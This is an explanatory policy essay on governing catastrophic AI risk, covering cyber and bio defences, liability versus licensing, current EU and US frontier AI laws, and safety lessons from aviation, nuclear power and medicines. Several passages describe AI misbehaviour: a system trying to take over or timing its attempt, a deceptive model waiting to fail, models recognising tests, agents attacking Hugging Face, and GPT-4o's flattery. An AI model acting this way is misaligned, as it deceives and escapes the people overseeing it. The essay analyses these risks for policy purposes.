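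Z.ai also gave defenders a head start by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. Two weeks is about enough time to write a patch for one serious flaw, but it leaves no time for anyone to install it.

Biosecurity measures can take even longer. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease, expanding vaccine production and developing a universal flu vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but still longer than any lag in the table. Researchers have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades without producing one. Defenders therefore need early warning or a long delay before dangerous abilities spread.

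In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens. The table doesn't show how much of that buffer is left, because neither Epoch AI's general index nor the cybersecurity tests measure that ability.

### Putting off a critical try

Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. Defenders can get the better model before criminals do. If the most advanced system itself tries to take over, defenders have no stronger model to prepare with, and the system may attack as soon as it appears.

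Resilience can still help because, as Carlsmith points out, a system needs more power to take over a stronger world. Better defences can therefore turn what would have been a critical try into a failure that people survive and learn from.

If AI systems' power to take over doubled every six months, making the world four times as hard to take over would delay the first critical try by a year. If people kept strengthening the world as fast as AI improved, that try would never come. But this calculation treats power as a single number, and a system would use whichever route was least defended. Securing every electrical grid would not stop a system that could take over by persuading officials.

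When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rates that model well below the strongest American ones, so defenders may not always need the best model, though the agents had still broken in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, calls this overstated because ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

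### When the defences depend on AI

*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and contain threats before people notice them. Such speed would help against a fast attack but leave people little chance to check whether the defending models were working properly. Bernardi and colleagues describe how institutions could come to rely on AI auditors because AI systems produce work that people can no longer check alone.

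Carlsmith worried that a guarding system might cooperate with the attacker, but defences can also fail together without any cooperation. Suppose a city has five defences that each fail in one attack out of ten. If they fail independently, all five fail in one attack out of 100,000. If they all use the same model, and one attack in 50 uses a trick that fools it, all five fail at least 2,000 times as often.

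Anthropic now sells Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code for flaws, and wants methods like those of its early partners to spread to millions of organizations. This would help many that have poor security. But if most of them relied on the same tool, any kind of flaw it missed would remain in all their systems, and an attacker who found it could exploit it in every one.

Organizations can reduce this risk by using models from different developers, although models trained in similar ways may share some weaknesses. It is safer to keep some protections that don't depend on AI, such as backup generators, stocks of protective equipment and practiced plans for restarting the grid. These can keep people alive during an attack, but somebody still has to regain control of the system that caused it.

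## Licences before harm, liability and incident reports after it

Backup generators and practised plans limit the damage from an AI failure, but they give developers no extra reason to prevent one. The law can give them a reason, either through rules that apply before harm occurs (ex ante), such as licences, or through rules that apply afterwards (ex post), such as liability and duties to report incidents. People who hold the one-try view want ex ante rules because no court could award damages for a failure that killed everyone. People who hold the many-try view can leave much more to ex post rules because they expect courts, companies and victims to survive most failures.

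### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide which kind of rule works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into symbols. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the company minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

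*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

But if the company has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, the company's own costs are:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Under liability, a company cannot lose more than it owns, and it pays nothing when nobody sues. The damages it pays match the harm it causes only if victims always sue and the company can always pay.

A frontier developer can expect to pay far less than the harm it risks. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a new model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $0.1 billion, even if its victims are certain to sue. It would refuse to spend $1 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent ten times that much expected harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with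 $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it has only its $100 million to lose.

Insurance does not close the gap, because the company has little reason to buy it. In the AI example, 99 per cent of a fair premium for full cover would pay for losses that the company would never bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion either. Insurers would also need to be able to check a customer's precautions to improve safety. Shavell notes that a safety device is easier to check than behavior, such as how well a utility trains its operators.

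The type of liability has some effect on how careful a company is. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than proper care. Suppose an AI company expects to pay $100 million for harm, and proper care would cost $60 million and halve the risk. Under strict liability, taking that care saves the company only $50 million, so it loses money. Under negligence, the same care frees it from liability and saves it the full $100 million, so the care is worth taking. But to apply negligence, a court has to know what proper care is, and for the most capable AI systems nobody can say with much confidence.

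Victims may also fail to sue. Someone who loses money to a criminal with an AI assistant may never learn which company's model the criminal used. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes the usual remedy of raising the damages. If only one victim in five can bring a successful case, a court should award five times the harm. But a company that might be unable to pay for a very large harm is even less likely to be able to pay five times as much.

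The best argument for liability is that a laboratory knows its own model much better than an agency does, and the threat of damages lets it choose its own precautions. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell also considers the case where the regulator knows something that the companies don't. An agency that collects incident reports from every laboratory could be in that position. If companies underestimate a danger, the threat of damages deters them even less, and on the one-try view they underestimate it badly.

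Running costs usually favor liability too, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while regulators have to inspect companies whether or not anything goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive, and by some estimates the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Only a few companies build frontier models, so inspecting all of them would cost little compared with the harm they could do.

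Shavell concludes that using both regulation and liability is generally best. Regulation sets a minimum standard, and the threat of damages leads the companies that pose the greatest risks to take more care than it requires. The minimum can therefore be lower than it would have to be without liability. But if a company's assets or the chance of a lawsuit is small enough, liability adds nothing, and the regulator's standard must control the risk alone.

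The right mix for AI depends on the harm. A court can deal with a leaked customer database. A disaster that costs hundreds of billions of dollars could bankrupt the developer, so regulators also need to set a minimum standard. After a permanent loss of human control, *q* is zero and the developer's size doesn't matter. Someone who thinks the irrecoverable share is large should therefore expect little from liability.

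### Permission before training or release

A licence works even if the company could never pay for the harm. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the case for requiring developers to get a licence before they release a new frontier model widely, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine. They add that this may not be enough, because someone could steal or leak the model before release, and they suggest a second licence for development. The Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, supports this suggestion.

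Anderljung and colleagues would use licences only for the riskiest activities, and only where other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively. Today's models are far more capable, so that judgment no longer settles whether to license them.

Licensing once had support from the industry. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, cites Sam Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, also told senators that the country needed licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed making a licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data-handling rules and incident reports. Under such a scheme, a company that hid an incident could lose its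 licence to operate, which would worry it more than most fines.

One objection is that regulators don't know what to require. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, uses Wildavsky's work to argue that no government committee can choose the right safety measures in advance. People often discover only afterwards whether a measure made them safer. The essay criticised SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would not have created licences, but the objection is stronger against licences, because an agency needs a standard for granting them.

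A supporter of the one-try view can answer that an agency with no good standard should refuse to grant licences. Licensing then has the problem Westover sees in audits of safety cases, because a strict agency would in effect ban new models and a lenient one would approve them on weak evidence.

Licences also favor large companies. If an application cost $50 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay it, while a university or a small firm could not. When the head of a leading laboratory asks for licences, critics can reasonably wonder whether he also wants fewer competitors. Anderljung and colleagues' limit on who needs a licence would reduce this problem, but the requirement would still affect any newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

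### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro who has mainly studied climate policy, thinks courts could do more about catastrophic risk than the sums above suggest. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that nobody could compensate for. He proposes that courts make companies pay for that risk earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for. If the accident could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) to reflect the larger risk.

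The company in the earlier example has $100 billion in assets and imposes $10 billion of expected harm on the world. If its model has an even chance of causing a smaller, related accident first, and the court would award $20 billion for that accident, the company expects to pay $10 billion and has about the right reason to be careful. If the chance of a smaller accident is only 5 per cent, the award would have to be $200 billion, which the company can't pay. In this example, the scheme stops working fully once that chance falls below 10 per cent, because the award needed is then more than the company's assets.

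In an essay for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely. He adds elsewhere that he isn't sure any politically viable policy would do much about such risks. An AI system that waited until it had a good chance of taking over would pose this kind of risk, so his proposal is weakest in the case that most worries the one-try side.

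Companies might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. Weil answers this objection in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A developer could, for example, train a model to avoid small break-ins that investigators would notice, without changing what the model would do with a real chance to seize power. Weil would therefore make the punitive damages depend heavily on how much the steps that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A court could award much more for an accident that better control of the model would have prevented than for one that a superficial fix would have prevented.

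A judge or jury would then have to put a dollar figure on how closely today's failures resemble a future catastrophe, a question on which researchers such as Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree. Existing law is also an obstacle, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident in the example did $50 million of damage, a $20 billion award would be 400 times the compensation.

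Weil also accepts that courts can't do much about racing between laboratories. If one laboratory's progress pushes its rivals to hurry and take less care, holding the first laboratory liable for their accidents would be neither fair nor practical.

Scholars also disagree about how central liability should be. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Anderljung want it mostly to fill gaps until governments regulate properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that AI companies impose risks on other people. He has a good case for harms that a company can pay for or that follow a near miss, because the company would pay for the risk without a regulator working out the right precautions. But his own concession supports his opponents when a catastrophe comes without warning.

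### What the law requires now

No government in Europe or the United States requires a developer to get a licence for a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

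A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. Developers who sign it report on a model's risks to the EU's AI Office by the time of release, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. They have 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses.

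Three US states have passed similar frontier safety laws. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that SB 53 left out the outside audits included in the vetoed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expects that audits could return under California's next governor.

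The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*, brought New York into line with California. The state thus replaced something fairly close to a licensing standard with a duty to disclose.

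Illinois added a check that the other two lack. Its SB 315, which passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But this is a compliance audit, which mainly shows whether a company did what it promised, so a company could pass by setting itself a lax standard and meeting it.

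| Law | Before release | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, often with outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | 15 days | State officials | $1 million per violation |
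| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | State officials, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are small. A $3 million fine equals a little over two days of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about half an hour for one that takes in $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company $1.5 billion. A state fine won't change the decision of a company that expects to earn much more by releasing a model early, though the bad publicity may still matter.

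The state laws also apply before release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts a risk as catastrophic if a model's development, storage, use or deployment could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally to the state's emergency agency. Officials might therefore learn of a dangerous system before its release, but only if the company has recognized the danger.

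On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on superintelligence, which addresses similar issues but is not legally binding. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no fine. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### Trading disclosure for protection from lawsuits

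None of the three state laws does much for victims. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that Illinois creates no private right of action, so only the state can sue a company for breaking the law. Victims can still sue for negligence, and a published framework could help them show that a company fell short of its own standard. But Illinois exempts some of the information it collects from public-records requests, so victims may never see the reports most useful to them.

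Some bills would go further and protect companies from liability in exchange for disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Its sponsor, Bill Cunningham, later became a chief co-sponsor of SB 315. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange with a stronger check. State-approved private bodies would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get a defence against some lawsuits.

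On Shavell's analysis, the effect of such a shield on safety depends on the size of the harm. If a disaster is far beyond what the company could pay, the threat of a lawsuit gave it little reason to take care anyway. But if the shield also covers disasters that a large company could afford, it removes a real reason to do more than the minimum. Under the Illinois bill, that minimum is publishing two documents, so the developer would have to do very little to be protected. If the shield covered near misses, it would also remove many of the cases that Weil's proposal depends on.

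### The dispute over a national law

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a common model. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, companies will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, which would create something like a national rule without an act of Congress.

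The Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some of these laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these federal measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy organization, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

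Congress does have that power. In June 2026, representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, staff and systems. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. Both the freeze and the audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

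The same two representatives also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. That would make the federal rules a minimum, but somebody would have to decide whether, for instance, a state law that demands faster incident reports but no audit is more protective.

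Neither proposal includes a licence. The outline that Amodei published on 30 November comes closer to one, because it would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. Its effect would depend on whether the government or the company decides that a model has met them.

### Mostly disclosure

Nearly all American law on catastrophic AI risk that is in force, or due to take effect in January 2027, requires disclosure. Developers have to tell the public how they plan to handle these risks and tell officials when something goes wrong. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks and has some power to act against a model, but developers don't need its approval before release. Liability comes almost entirely from older law that wasn't written with AI in mind, and some bills would reduce that liability.

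This fits the many-try view better than the one-try view. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Incident reports could also give regulators the cross-company knowledge that Shavell's model requires, and so help them write better rules later.

But the laws meet only part of the many-try side's needs. A 72-hour deadline does not guarantee that anyone will find the cause of a failure, and other developers cannot learn from reports that officials keep to themselves. People on the one-try side get an earlier view of systems in internal use. If a report described one of these systems as able to take over, state officials would have no licence to revoke and could impose a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation.

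## What aviation, nuclear power and medicines show

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite older industries. *Certified Safe* presents the American aviation and drug regulators as agencies that successfully require approval before sale. But John Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that tests and rules alone could never have made airliners as safe as they are, and that engineers achieved this safety by learning from decades of failures.

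### Aviation

An American airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. In its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA sets a stricter limit on how often a failure may happen the worse its effects are:

| Severity | Effect of the failure | Roughly how often it may happen |
|---|---|---|
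| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Once in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Once in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure. If system failures may cause at most one accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, then each failure may happen at most once in a billion hours. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

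No manufacturer could fly enough test hours to demonstrate such a rate, so the FAA relies on analysis and a disciplined design process as well as tests. Its staff can't check all of this work. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, describes the result as regulating "the social in lieu of the technical", meaning officials largely judge whether they can trust the engineers.

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It has been fully independent since 1975, so it can criticize the FAA as well as manufacturers and airlines. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from it.

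Pilots can report near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. NASA removes names from the reports and shares them. The FAA normally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days.

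According to Downer, aircraft engineers calculated and tested whatever they could, then studied crashes and close calls to find what they had missed. Each tenfold improvement in reliability required them to account for events ten times rarer. Manufacturers also kept the basic design of airliners stable, which made lessons from one aircraft more useful for others, though it often meant delaying or giving up new materials and technologies that promised a commercial advantage.

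*Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (MIT News) reports that airline passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification and learning went on together, so we can't tell from this 39-fold improvement how much certification contributed. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that regulation and international safety protocols contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement, but that claim doesn't establish how much certification contributed either.

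In 2018–22, airline passengers' risk of death per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the strongest. Airlines in both groups mostly fly certified Boeing and Airbus jets, so much of the gap probably comes from training, maintenance and oversight after certification.

Certification and learning both failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Its software could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a false activation and correct it within seconds, so it did not treat one as catastrophic. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died.

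The FAA then estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency reminded pilots how to override the software and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia 132 days after the first, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

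As Congress instructed in a 2020 law, the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasizes clear documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. If specialists judge the warning recognizable and the workload reasonable, manufacturers may still assume that pilots will act correctly.

*If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen"*, in The New Atlantis, uses the 737 MAX as one example of how often well-placed observers know almost immediately what caused a disaster, and sometimes warned of it beforehand. Companies can also lose what they have learned. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because somebody had left out bolts. Downer sees this as a sign that Boeing was losing habits that regulators could never fully write into rules.

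### Nuclear power

To get the government's permission to build and run a reactor, an American power company has to show that the plant would withstand a set of specified accidents. In 1975, a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen added a method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, for estimating how likely a severe accident is. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and work out what happens if each safety system works or fails. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence should damage the core about once in 100,000 years. The analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences they can think of that would damage the core.

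Rasmussen's team estimated that each reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance per year of a core melting. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Thinking it had closed, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. They recovered, partly because the reactor was at low power, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

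American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later in 1979 to spread such lessons. It sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each reactor, and its ratings affect the owners' insurance premiums. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, called the operators "hostages of each other", because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. By the industry's own figures, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s.

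The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl also came after a warning. In that type of reactor, inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. Soviet engineers had seen this at another plant in 1983, but Chernobyl's operators did not know how dangerous it was. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky points out that reactors of this design ran for years before one exploded, and that their engineers had a written theory of why they shouldn't explode. In 1989, operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to inspect each other's plants and share reports of failures.

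By the time a tsunami caused three cores to melt at Fukushima in March 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The three accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima ruined five cores. That is about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years and one ruined core per 2,900. Regulators commonly aim for no more than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

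Three accidents are too few to be sure that the target was missed, though it looks that way. If the true rate had been one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least three by then would have been about 18 per cent. At Rasmussen's rate of one per 20,000, it would have been about 4 per cent, though his study covered American reactors and not Chernobyl's design. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below one per 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or almost 70 years for the roughly 440 reactors in use.

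Checking these predictions against experience therefore takes a long time. In his essay *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the risk analyst Epstein argues that the value of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lies in working through possible accidents, not in the final number. He complains that models of modern plants have become too large for anyone to review and concentrate on disturbances people already know about.

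Stricter rules after Three Mile Island also made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. A United Nations-led review expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. Delaying a reactor could therefore also cause deaths if more coal was burned in its place, although the individual victims could not be identified.

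### Medicines

American drug law began with rules about labels, under which a seller could market a poison if the label was accurate. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake oil in 1916, found mostly mineral oil, and got him fined $20.

In 1937, the Massengill company dissolved an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

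Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time, so the regulator had to act to stop it. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more evidence. Doctors in other countries then found that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. West German authorities had allowed it from 1957, and it was in use there for four years before it was withdrawn.

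Kelsey's demands are the best example in the three industries of the value of caution before use, because they protected people before anyone had identified the main danger. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and barred them from selling it until the FDA had actively approved it.

Companies now test a drug in stages. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in a small number of healthy people. Phase II and III trials test safety and benefit in patients, and the largest often include thousands. After approval, the FDA can demand further trials, collect reports of side effects, change the warnings or have the drug withdrawn.

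Large trials did not prevent the harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected people against heart attacks. In 2004, a longer trial against a placebo confirmed the danger, and Merck withdrew the drug. The FDA's David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

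Doctors could connect thalidomide to birth defects because the defects were otherwise very rare. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Some harms can therefore go unnoticed even in widespread use, and detecting them requires a controlled experiment.

In a 2017 study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They found that 71 of them, or 32 per cent, later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public alert. The first such action typically came 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the medicines, or 1.4 per cent, were withdrawn for safety reasons. In an earlier count, companies had withdrawn for safety reasons 3.5 per cent of medicines approved between 1980 and 2009. Medicine has no safety figure as clear as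 aviation's deaths per boarding, and the lower withdrawal rate does not establish that medicines became safer, because the periods overlap and the newer medicines had had less time to show problems.

Companies also have less reason to keep testing a product once they can sell it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

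Delaying a medicine can also harm patients. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to fund faster drug reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life through earlier access. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most 56,000. By these estimates, faster review saved at least two and a half times as many years as it lost. But the FDA was reviewing the same trials faster, so this doesn't support skipping them.

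### What made learning possible

These histories don't support a choice between certification and learning. Most of the rules before use came from earlier disasters, and later disasters showed what the rules had missed. But people could learn from them only under certain conditions, and AI developers don't have all of these:

| Condition | Older industries | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is limited | A crash, meltdown or bad drug leaves others able to respond, though contamination can last for decades | True of failures so far; the one-try view denies it for much stronger systems |
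| Similar units stay in use for a long time | True of airliners and medicines, less so of reactors, which are few and varied | Copies of a model are identical, but a new model often replaces it within months |
| Investigators can find the cause | Usually possible for aircraft and reactors; medicines may need a large trial | Sometimes possible, but nobody can fully explain a model's behavior |
| Investigators are independent | Strongest in aviation, where the law guarantees access | Outside investigators mostly depend on the company's permission |
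| Somebody can ground or withdraw the product | Regulators have this power in all three industries | Companies can withdraw models they host; nobody can recall published weights |

The one-try side cares most about whether the harm from a failure is limited. Aviation became safe over decades in which crashes killed thousands of people, but no crash prevented other people from improving the next aircraft.

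These industries also offer some evidence that smaller failures come first. In well-tested software, the remaining failures tend to be rare and severe. Epstein reports the engineer Herb Hecht's finding that every such program that failed when three rare events coincided also failed, perhaps less severely, with two. Three-quarters of those that failed with two also failed with one. The near misses before the TWA crash and Three Mile Island fit this pattern. But the one-try side fears that a deceptive AI system would wait for a better opportunity to fail, which this software did not do. Some AI models also recognize tests, unlike aircraft and drugs.

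AI developers can discover some faults quickly because millions of people can use identical copies of a model on its first day. OpenAI found the GPT-4o update's excessive flattery within three days, compared with the 4.2 years in Downing's study. But if a company released a new model every four months, a harm that took 4.2 years to notice would come to light about a dozen generations too late. Quick turnover therefore favors learning about frequent, obvious faults. A flaw also reaches every copy at once, whereas cracks usually appear in a few aircraft before the rest of the fleet.

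Long-lived designs let regulators act on a single accident. After a UPS MD-11 cargo jet crashed in November 2025, investigators suspected a fracture in the structure holding an engine to the wing. According to Ask the Pilot's *Thoughts on the UPS Crash* (2025), the FAA soon grounded all MD-11s and later the few remaining DC-10s, an older type that shares many of the same parts. An AI regulator would find it harder to tell which other models shared a fault, because two models with similar designs can behave differently after different training.

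### Borrowing from these industries for AI

Supporters of mandatory approval for AI models mostly cite its effect on companies' incentives. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that drug companies have a strong reason to obey the law because they can't sell a product without approval, while large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of business. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company needs approval for future products too, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust even after one product succeeds.

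The analogy with nuclear power appeals to people who want governments to control AI before it is used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that training a frontier model requires so many chips and so much electricity that governments can detect it and few companies can afford it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Those on domestic safety are fairly optimistic. Their proposals include requiring developers to show that risks stay below a fixed threshold, giving one agency the power to audit developers, and deciding in advance which events developers must report.

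The physical resemblance between AI and nuclear technology largely ends after training, because people can copy a finished model far more easily than a reactor or a stock of uranium. Critics cited in Hatz's review also point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it changes much faster, and that people disagree about its dangers more than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, because finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI can stop governments from copying it.

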